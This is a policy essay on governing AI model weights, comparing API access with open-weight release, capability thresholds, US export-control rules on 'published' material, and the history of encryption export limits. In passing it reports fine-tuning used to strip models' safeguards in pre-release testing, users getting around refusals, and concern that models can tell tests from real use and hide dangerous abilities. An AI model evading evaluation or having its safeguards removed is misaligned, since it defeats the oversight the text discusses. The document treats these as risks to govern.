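# Open Publication and Controlled Access: Governing AI Model Weights Under Capability Thresholds

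## Model weights, API access and capability thresholds

Laws on dangerous technology usually set a threshold, so that strict rules apply only to the dangerous items, and treat publicly available material differently from material its holder restricts. Export controls and rules on cryptography and hazardous biological research follow this pattern. Lawmakers now face the same choices over artificial intelligence. A company with a powerful AI model can let people use it through the company's servers, or publish the model online for anyone to copy. How the law should treat each option is still unsettled.

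### Weights and what it takes to run them

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and their final values hold whatever the model has learned. Training is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

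GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 750 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up about 1.5 terabytes. JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, a compressed copy that stores most weights in a single byte, takes up about 756 gigabytes and can fit on an external hard drive.

Running the model is harder than storing it, because the processors need the weights in their own fast memory. According to *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the one-byte version fits on a single server with eight H200 chips of 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all. The two-byte version needs several servers. Few people own such equipment, which is why *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described hardware as a barrier to access even where the weights are free. People who can pay can rent suitable machines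 from cloud companies by the hour. Smaller models need much less hardware, and some open-weight models run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. People often call them "open source", but most developers who release weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) single them out as the component that lets others repurpose a model, and they doubt that licence terms forbidding certain uses do much to prevent those uses.

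### API access and download compared

With access through an application programming interface (API), the model's weights never leave the provider's servers. The user's software sends a request over the internet, and the provider runs the model and sends back the output. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Z.ai's API price as $1.40 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $4.40 per million output tokens.

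An API provider can log each request, screen it for signs of misuse and decline to answer, because every request passes through its machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing group Concordia AI and Z.ai, concede that API providers see little of what their customers do afterwards. Once a user downloads the weights, however, the developer sees none of that user's activity. This privacy is a reason for a hospital with confidential records to prefer open weights, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists private hosting among their benefits.

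Whoever holds the weights can also change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples or tasks. This shifts the weights slightly and costs far less than training from the beginning. Fine-tuning can add ability, as when Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by fine-tuning alone and the score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. It can also remove safeguards. Before releasing its Inkling models, the US company Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, to find out what a stranger could do with the weights. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the altered copies were no more dangerous than open models already available.

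API customers cannot access the weights directly. Some providers sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies training examples and the provider keeps the resulting model on its own servers. Tse and colleagues warn that customers can use this service to override a model's safety training, as they could with downloaded weights, though the provider can still monitor their use and cut off their access.

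API access and published weights differ most sharply in whether a developer can withdraw a model. A provider that discovers a problem with a model it serves through an API can patch it overnight or switch it off for everybody. A developer that has published weights can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take the file down. Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual misusers, but copies on private disks remain, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Users also benefit from this lack of control because, as AISI notes, nobody else can change or discontinue a model that they run themselves.

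An API provider can ask customers who they are and turn some of them away. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at breaking into software. Tse and colleagues write that a single release of open weights reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations all at once, with no way to admit only some of them. These groups also help one another. A professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model, which an ordinary user then only needs to download.

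The same model can be available in both forms. API controls are effective only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. Open-weight models can also reach people through an API, because any firm with enough hardware can download one and sell access to it. Tse and colleagues count these hosts among the main points of control that remain after a release, since they can monitor and ban their customers. However, a banned customer can still switch to another host or download the weights.

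### From internal use to unrestricted download

Solaiman proposed treating release as a gradient instead of a choice between open and closed, and most later writers have followed her. Dividing that gradient into five steps is enough for most legal purposes.

| Step | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer | Google's Flamingo |
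| Access for vetted partners | Organisations that the developer selects | The developer | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at first |
| General API access | Anyone who opens an account and keeps to the terms | The developer | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Gated download | People who meet a condition set for the download | The developer and everyone who has met the condition | A copy of Mistral Large 3 on Hugging Face |
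| Unrestricted download | Anyone | Anyone | DeepSeek R1 |

Access for vetted partners mainly gives defenders a head start. In 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let a small group of trusted organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so that they could repair their systems before such a model reached the public. Thinking Machines compare this to telling a software company about a flaw privately and giving it time to issue a fix.

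A gated download restricts who can obtain a model, but approved users receive the whole file, and the developer then depends on their good faith. Gates vary greatly in strictness. To download the copy of Mistral AI's model in the table, users must agree to share their contact information; a stricter gate might require proof of a research post. Solaiman judged gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share files with each other and the developer cannot fully monitor this, though she thought it still had some value as an obstacle.

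A model can move through several of these steps quickly. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API. The journalists Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM 5.3*, a catalogue page from the cloud company Vultr, dates the release to 28 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after that. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

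### Three ways to draw a threshold

The simplest threshold is a list of names. A rule on dangerous pathogens can name the viruses and bacteria it covers, and a laboratory manager can check a vial against the list in a minute, with no measurement and little room for dispute. However, the rule doesn't cover anything new until an official adds it. New AI models would constantly fall outside such a list. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, and anyone can fine-tune a listed model and upload it under another name.

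A rule based on a technical parameter covers new items automatically. In cryptography the usual parameter is the length of the secret key in binary digits. Each extra digit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so for a sound cipher the length is a good guide to its strength against guessing. The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it from their chips and running time before training starts, without running a hazardous experiment. The number of weights is even easier to establish. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, used such a cut-off. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, as NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted in 2024.

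Size and training compute track danger much less closely than key length tracks the strength of a cipher. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same size and architecture, so both fall on the same side of any size threshold, although GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high at building attacks. A compute threshold would count the additional training but not measure what the model learned from it. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A count of training operations does not capture the gains from this longer computation.

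The remaining option is to test what the model can do. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model attempts a 32-step attack on the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and the testers record how far it gets. Unlike the model's name or size, the result is direct evidence about how dangerous the model is.

Evidence of a model's capabilities is slow to obtain and easy to dispute. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. A low score does not prove that a model is safe, since testers with better tools or more patience might elicit stronger performance; AISI believes its own set-up slightly underrates open-weight models. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues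 fear could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold also depends on which result is counted. In Z.ai's own testing, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench. When the US and UK institutes ran 41 tasks from the same benchmark, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is making the target computer run code of the attacker's choosing. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it 20 times on average. Kimi K3 would therefore cross a threshold set at a score of 30 per cent but not one set at the most serious outcome.

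A regulator can combine the methods, for instance by using a cheap number to decide which developers have to take the expensive test.

### A model just over the line

Suppose a rule sets its capability threshold at 50 out of 100 tasks in a test of attacks on computer networks, with the model's refusals switched off. A developer finishes Model X, which is about the size of GLM-5.3, and it completes 52 tasks. With its refusals on, it completes only four because it refuses nearly all the others. No model already available for download has completed more than 40.

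If the developer offers Model X through an API, the public gets the version that completes four. Some users will get around the refusals, but the developer will have a chance to notice them, close their accounts and fix the weakness. If a better test next month puts the true figure at 70, the developer can withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone able to fine-tune a model and rent a server can have a version that completes 52 from the first day. People who can do neither will be able to get one before long, once somebody shares an altered copy. If a later test then put the figure at 70, the developer could not withdraw the weights.

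Defenders can also benefit from open weights. Axios reported that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests for help. A security team that has Model X's weights can use the model without a provider's permission. The harm from a release also depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models, tools and publications already make possible. The added risk may be considerable with open models at 40, but it would be slight with several at 51.

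Writers disagree about whether rules should treat open weights more strictly than API access. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights may need a lower capability threshold because open release lacks the controls that reduce some of the risk. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the same safety review for both. He was objecting to a voluntary US programme that apparently examined closed models but not open ones, so the models with fewer controls after release also received less scrutiny before it. Export law has similarly been more lenient, traditionally, towards material that meets its technical definition of "published" than towards the same material in private hands. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, adds that once the weights are released, export controls work only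 at certain chokepoints.

Model X has the same weights and the same score whether the developer releases it for download or through an API, so its capability alone gives no reason to distinguish the two. Can a rule still treat the download differently? If so, would the reason be the developer's loss of control or the act of publication itself?

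## What counts as published in export control law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US export controls on dual-use items, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Software and technical information, however dangerous, are generally no longer subject to the EAR once they meet its definition of "published". Model weights do not fit that definition neatly.

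### How an item comes to need a licence

An exporter first has to find out whether the item is "subject to the EAR", which means within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this includes everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with US parts or know-how. If neither the item nor the exporter's activity is subject to the EAR, the exporter has no duties under them.

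The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The letter in the code shows the kind of item, so encryption software comes under 5D002 and encryption technology under 5E002. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99.

The exporter only then asks whether the transaction needs a licence. The answer depends on the item, its destination, its user and its use, according to BIS guidance reproduced on the website of the insurer Steamship Mutual. An EAR99 product can usually go to Canada without a licence but may need one for an embargoed country.

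Published software is outside BIS's jurisdiction for every destination and recipient, so the control list doesn't apply to it. But BIS also has jurisdiction over some activities of US persons, including activities related to foreign nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An American who helped a foreign weapons programme run a freely downloadable model could break those rules even though the model itself is not subject to them.

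### Exports that never cross a border

Exporting an item means sending or taking it out of the United States in any manner, including electronically. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts. BIS calls this a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Giving source code to an engineer in California on a work visa can therefore be an export. The deemed export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a machine runs.

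A release has to reveal something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that set the current definitions of most of these terms, explains that a brief look at a machine does not necessarily release the technology needed to build it. Potential access to a file is not a release either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. This information can be a blueprint, a formula or a spoken explanation. Information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, even if it is unpublished.

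### The general rule

Section 734.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines "published", and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the text in force in August 2026. Under paragraph (a), unclassified technology or software is published once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

Paragraph (a) goes on to five examples, introduced by "such as", so the list is open:

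- subscriptions available to anyone who wants to buy the information;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can generally attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a publicly available website;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge" to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

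The last example protects material that is not yet published. An author can send a paper to a foreign editor and still comply with the rule even if the editor rejects it.

BIS applied the definition to everyday situations in its answers to frequently asked questions on the *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). A doctoral thesis readily available in the university library is published, but one available only elsewhere in the institution may not be. A conference can be open even if the organisers invite only leading researchers, as long as all technically qualified people are eligible to attend and attendees may take notes. BIS does not treat copyright as a restriction on further dissemination, since otherwise hardly any book would count as published.

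Some commenters on the draft rule thought it too generous. One called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time for the material to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that anything published in this sense is not subject to the EAR. Paragraph (a) has no test of how harmful the material is.

### Two exceptions

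Paragraph (b) makes an exception for published encryption software in entry 5D002, which stays subject to the EAR unless its source code meets further conditions elsewhere in the regulations. Encryption source code in a printed book is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk stays subject to it until it meets those conditions.

An older version of the rule combined publication with a technical threshold. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the exclusion for publicly available software did not cover mass-market encryption software with a symmetric key longer than 64 bits, so two equally public programs could have different legal status if one used a longer key. This is a closer precedent for a capability threshold on open-weight models than the general rule.

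In the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), encryption was still the only exception. BIS added the second, paragraph (c), in January 2020, during a long legal fight over files for printing guns. Under paragraph (c), software or technology for making a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR after it is posted on the internet if the file meets two conditions. It must be in an electronic format such as G-code, a language of instructions for machine tools, and it must be ready for insertion into a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer. Paragraph (c) does not cover a written description that a gunsmith would have to interpret, because a machine could not use it directly. The paragraph covered one entry on the control list in the early-2024 text of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), and it has covered four since an amendment that April.

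What counts as published is therefore a policy choice. BIS has twice kept a kind of file under control after publication, once because of what the software does and once because of how directly a machine can use it. A weights file resembles the gun file in one respect, since a computer can run a model from it but a person can learn almost nothing from reading it. But neither exception mentions weights, so the resemblance has no legal effect until BIS writes a rule.

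Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives two reasons for exempting published material: controls on widely available information would be futile, and they would restrict legitimate research and public discourse. Futility is a much weaker reason to exempt the first upload of a file than to exempt copies of one already widely shared, because until the first upload the developer holds the only copies and a control could work. The exemption for first publication therefore rests mainly on the concern for research and debate, which the government decided was not enough to exempt encryption and gun files.

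### Research that somebody intends to publish

Section 734.8 covers research results that have not yet been published. Technology or software that comes out of fundamental research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Both company and university research can qualify. In one of BIS's examples, British and American universities studying the Marburg virus together can exchange methods and results without a licence, but they need one to ship samples of the virus to Britain.

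If a scientist leaves some results out of a paper because of security concerns, those results become subject to the EAR, while the rest of the paper stays outside it. Results that a company decides to keep proprietary also become subject to the EAR.

Oddly, this means that BIS keeps jurisdiction over AI model weights that a developer withholds because they are dangerous, but not over equally dangerous weights that another developer publishes. The rule makes sense for an agency that wants to protect secrets without interfering in open science, but it does not separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

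### The arms regulations and the international texts

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and their technical data. These regulations would apply to weights only if the weights counted as technical data or software for a weapon on the US Munitions List. ITAR excludes information in the "public domain", which *§ 120.34*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines as published information that is generally accessible to the public through any of several listed channels, such as bookshops, libraries, patents and conferences held in the United States.

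The ITAR list does not include the words "such as", and Just Security reads it as exhaustive. On that reading, a document can meet the EAR's broader definition but not the ITAR's. The list has no entry for internet posting. The closest is public release in any form, which counts only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency", so someone who posts missile data on a website without that approval cannot rely on it. The entries for bookshops and libraries do not require approval, but in 2015 the State Department proposed denying public-domain status to anything released without official authorisation. BIS was revising its own definitions at the same time. It received thirty comments opposing a provision in the State Department's definition and replied that the EAR had no corresponding provision.

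Other countries mostly share the EAR's basic test. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items to control. Its General Technology Note and General Software Note exempt technology and software "in the public domain", defined as made available without restrictions on further dissemination, even if copyrighted. The annex to the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation uses the same definition. In 2016, BIS described its own wording as substantially the same as Wassenaar's.

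The exceptions differ, however, even among governments that agree on what publication means. Wassenaar and the EU have a separate release for software on general retail sale that excludes encryption products, but their release for public-domain software has no such limit. An encryption program that its author gives away online can therefore be free of control in the EU, while the EAR still require its source code to meet extra conditions.

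### Are weights software or technology?

The exclusion for published material applies only to "technology" and "software", and weights are not obviously either. The EAR defines software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. A weights file contains only numbers, and the instructions are in a separate program. One could reply that the weights and the program only work together, and that the weights are part of the software like any other file it needs.

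The definition of "technology" fits the weights better. If the item is the complete model, the weights are information necessary for its operation. The fit is still awkward, because the weights make up most of the model they are supposed to be information about.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified model weights as technology when it first wrote a control on them. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed the control, which covered the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, in entry 4E091, where the E stands for technology. The law firm King & Spalding listed it under "technology controls" in *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Another firm, WilmerHale, pointed out in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that the entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting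 code. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, so the classification is good evidence only of how the agency understands its own terms.

Whether model weights count as technology or software makes no difference once they are published, since paragraph (a) treats both categories alike. Inside a laboratory, however, showing controlled weights to a foreign engineer in California is a deemed export if the weights are technology, but not if they are software in the form of object code. If they were neither, they would be information outside the EAR even while the developer kept them secret.

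### Weights at the edge of the definition

Suppose that a US company made Model X, the imaginary model that completes 52 of 100 hacking tasks, and that BIS has put weights of its kind on the control list. If the company posts the weights on an open website and lets everyone copy and share them, they count as published, regardless of the model's score.

Whether an open-weight model counts as published may depend on its licence. WilmerHale expected many open-weight models to escape the 2025 control, "depending on the terms of their license". A forum post, *The Open Weight Paradox*, claimed that every open-weight model qualifies automatically. The wording of paragraph (a) favours WilmerHale's view, because a file that anyone can download may still come with limits on passing it on.

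A clause that forbids users to attack computer networks restricts what they do with Model X, but it does not restrict dissemination if they may still give the file to anybody. A clause that forbids sharing does appear to restrict dissemination, which would keep the weights from counting as published. The company could argue that this clause adds nothing to copyright, which already stops the buyer of a novel from copying it and which BIS does not treat as a restriction. That argument would not help if users also had to promise confidentiality, and it is weak in any case because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

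The other half of the test is whether the public can get the file, which comes into question when a developer puts conditions on downloading it. A form that asks for contact details, like the one on the copy of Mistral's model, excludes nobody who is willing to fill it in. BIS accepts that a library with access controls for physical security is still open to the public. A company that approves applicants one by one and forbids them to share the weights has given them only to selected recipients. Limiting access to qualified researchers falls between these cases. The conference rule gives some support for treating such weights as published, since organisers may choose participants by scientific competence, but those participants must be free to take away a record.

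Price could also once keep a work from counting as published. *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, reproduces an earlier EAR text under which software counted as published if it was free or its price did not exceed the cost of reproduction and distribution. In an official example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, technical handbooks that cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000 did not count as published.

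The current text sets no price limit and requires only that anyone who wants to subscribe can do so. A company that sold Model X's weights to anyone for $15,000 would therefore have a fair case that they were published. The case isn't certain, because BIS said that its 2016 rewording kept the same scope, and it still expects conference fees to be reasonably related to costs. In practice, the contract is likely to be a bigger problem than the price, because a company that makes its money by selling copies will forbid its customers to give them away. An API subscription doesn't raise the same question, because the subscriber never receives the weights. According to Just Security, a public chatbot doesn't publish its answers, because it produces each one for a particular user.

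Paragraph (a) leaves a gap for leaked weights because it does not require the owner to be the one who makes the material available. When a commenter pointed this out, BIS agreed and replied that other laws deal with such cases. If a thief puts Model X on an open website, the weights appear to be published, and people who copy them from there need no export licence, whatever claims the owner may have against them. Weights leaked only within a private chat group have not reached the public, so their export status does not change.

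Anyone who uses a password or a hack to release controlled technology to themselves needs the same authorisation they would need to export it. BIS added this provision in 2016 to make clear that the hacker, not the unwitting victim, causes the release.

Finally, suppose that the company plans to post Model X next week. If the weights come from fundamental research that the company intends to publish, its best argument that they are already outside the EAR is section 734.8. BIS considered a similar case, in which a scientist at an industrial laboratory wanted to discuss unpublished laser research with a Vietnamese colleague. The results were subject to the EAR while the employer was reviewing them and could still decide to withhold them, but not once the employer had cleared them and the scientist intended to publish.

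Safety testing before a release looks like a review of the first kind if a bad result would stop the release. Model X would then be subject to the EAR during the tests, and before sending the weights to a tester abroad, the company would need any licence the control list required. A developer that had firmly decided to publish without testing would be in a better legal position during the same week.

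### Whether the first upload can need a licence

Under the EAR's general rule, publishing controlled technology does not itself require a licence. In its 2016 answers, BIS considers a scientist who wants to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign journal. It says no licence is necessary, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Uploading Model X to a public website is the same kind of transaction, and paragraph (a) lists internet posting among its examples. The upload can therefore take controlled weights outside the regulations without a breach. The 2025 control on weights followed this principle by exempting any model published under paragraph (a).

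BIS can set different rules, as it has for encryption. Posting controlled encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach is itself an export, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. Paragraph (c) has a similar effect on gun files. They remain subject to the EAR after posting, so BIS can require a licence to post them.

EU law is less clear. It counts making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, while its public-domain definition covers what somebody has already made available. Together, these rules could require a licence for the first upload of any item on the EU list. The Dutch government took a comparable view in 2012, when it made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent a paper on bird flu to an American journal.

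To require a licence for posting Model X's weights, BIS would have to put them on the control list and add a third exception to section 734.7. That exception would need a threshold, or it would cover every small model on Hugging Face. It would also invite a court challenge as a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing.

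## Cryptography: key-length thresholds and published source code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only a person with the right key can read it. Banks and hospitals rely on it, but so do spies and criminals. For decades the US government regulated its export like that of weapons. The rules set a threshold for key length and gave published code special treatment. Officials have since raised the threshold several times and largely stopped controlling published code.

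### From the munitions list to the Commerce list

Until 1983, every export of a cryptographic product needed an individual licence from the State Department because cryptography was on the US Munitions List. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found two main purposes behind the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes foreign communications harder for US intelligence agencies to read, though senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run. The other was to keep the government informed, since companies had to explain a product to officials before exporting it.

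The State Department relaxed the controls in stages. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used either the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. The State Department checked each product by sending the company a sample text and a key, then comparing the encrypted result with the correct answer. The software also had to prevent users from altering the encryption or lengthening the key. The move to the Commerce list usually covered only object code. Source code generally stayed on the munitions list because a programmer could easily edit it to use a longer key, such as 128 bits.

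On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered a general transfer of non-military encryption to the Commerce list. In a memorandum the same day, the White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the market to the US economy. But Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, attached conditions that kept the controls strict. He exempted encryption from the usual requirement that Commerce officials consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. He also declared that encryption software was not "technology", because the government controlled it for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey.

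The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that later became BIS, carried out the order in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Mass-market software with 40-bit RC2 or RC4 could leave the special encryption controls after a review of seven working days. Companies could also export products with 56-bit keys until the end of 1998, but only if they promised to develop or market "key recovery" products and reported their progress every six months. Key recovery let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. An approved agent would hold the keys and hand them over within two hours of a request. Most other encryption exports needed a licence for every country except Canada.

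### What one extra bit does

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The simplest attack is brute force, which means trying keys one after another until the message becomes readable. On average, the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ keys.

The 56-bit limit matched the key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key. According to the National Research Council, a revision made with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, shortened the key to 56 bits, and critics suspected the agency of weakening the cipher on purpose.

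In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, announced a machine that broke DES by brute force. According to EFF, officials had claimed that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to read a single DES message. EFF's machine cost less than $250,000 and was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. It took 56 hours to find the key in a public contest. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet.

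Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, a page on the project, puts the machine's speed at about 90 billion keys per second. A 56-bit key has 72,057,594,037,927,936 possible values. Dividing that number by 90 billion gives about 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, to try them all, and about four and a half days for an average search. The machine had therefore tried only about a quarter of the keys when it found the right one. The same division for other key lengths gives these averages:

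| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 90 billion keys per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 4.6 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 3.2 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

A key search would have broken the 40-bit products that companies could export most easily in 1996 within seconds. No plausible increase in the number of machines would make a search practical for the 128-bit keys at the other end of the table, so an attacker would need a flaw in the cipher, a stolen key or some other way around the search.

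### Why the number aged

A key-length threshold in a regulation stays the same until somebody rewrites it, even as computers get cheaper. If the cost of trying a key halves every two years, a key of fixed length loses the equivalent of one bit of strength in that time, and after 16 years a machine as fast as EFF's would cost about $1,000. Cryptographers had forecast the falling cost of such a machine, some of them in the late 1970s, and Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) noted that the forecasts had been accurate.

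The government wanted foreign users to have encryption that US intelligence could still break. But if an intelligence agency can search all the keys of a given length one year, a business rival may be able to do so a few years later. EFF's director, Barry Steinhardt, warned companies that if a small nonprofit could crack DES, their competitors could too. The security of a given key length declined fairly predictably, so officials could have written a limit that rose on a schedule, but they kept fixed numbers and revised them.

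The White House announced looser rules in September 1998, two months after EFF's announcement. The timing does not prove that the machine influenced the decision, since the 56-bit concession was due to expire in December anyway. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) then let companies export many 56-bit products after a technical review, without a key-recovery plan. Companies could also export products with keys of any length to some buyers, including foreign subsidiaries of US companies and, in listed countries, insurers and online merchants.

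The larger change came on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export products of any key length to non-government users after a review, except in embargoed countries. Retail products could also go to foreign governments. The 2000 rule raised the threshold for mass-market products to 64 bits, as the Wassenaar states had agreed, and products up to that length no longer needed a licence once officials had reviewed them. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended similar treatment to mass-market products above 64 bits, after a 30-day review.

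| Date | Symmetric key length | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits, RC2 or RC4 only | Mass-market software could move to the Commerce list |
| December 1996 | 40 bits, RC2 or RC4 only | Seven-day review for mass-market software |
| December 1996 | Up to 56 bits | Export allowed for two years in return for key-recovery commitments |
| December 1998 | Up to 56 bits | Export of many products after review, without those commitments |
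| January 2000 | Up to 64 bits | No licence for mass-market products after review |
| January 2000 | Any length | Export to most non-government users after review |
| June 2002 | Above 64 bits | No licence for mass-market products to most destinations after a 30-day review |
| Now | Above 56 bits | Entry into the main encryption category, with broad exceptions |

The limits in the table apply to symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. Asymmetric ciphers use two related keys, and an attacker can exploit the relation between them instead of trying every key. They therefore need longer keys for the same protection. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the main encryption entry now covers symmetric ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits, methods such as RSA above 512 bits, and elliptic curves above 112 bits. The Commerce Department's *Commerce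 Control List* of 2001 already included these figures.

In 2019, BIS added to the list some post-quantum ciphers, which are designed to resist quantum computers. ArentFox Schiff's *Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms! Air Launch Platforms! BIS Adds Five New Technologies* explains that the agency then dropped the phrase "or equivalent" after "56 bits" in the test for technical accuracy, because these ciphers are hard to compare with older ones.

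The 56-bit threshold has survived because it now restricts much less. Almost all ordinary products exceed it, since they now use keys of 128 bits or more. Most can still be exported under a licence exception, and mass-market products can leave the special encryption controls altogether. A company whose product exceeds the threshold mainly has to classify it correctly and, in some cases, submit paperwork to BIS.

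### The same code in a book and on a disk

The rules for published code developed separately from the key-length limits. In February 1994 Phil Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. Robinson (1994) replied for the department in *Response to CJ request for Applied Cryptography* that it did not, because the book was in the public domain. He added that this ruling did not cover two disks of source code that readers could order from the author.

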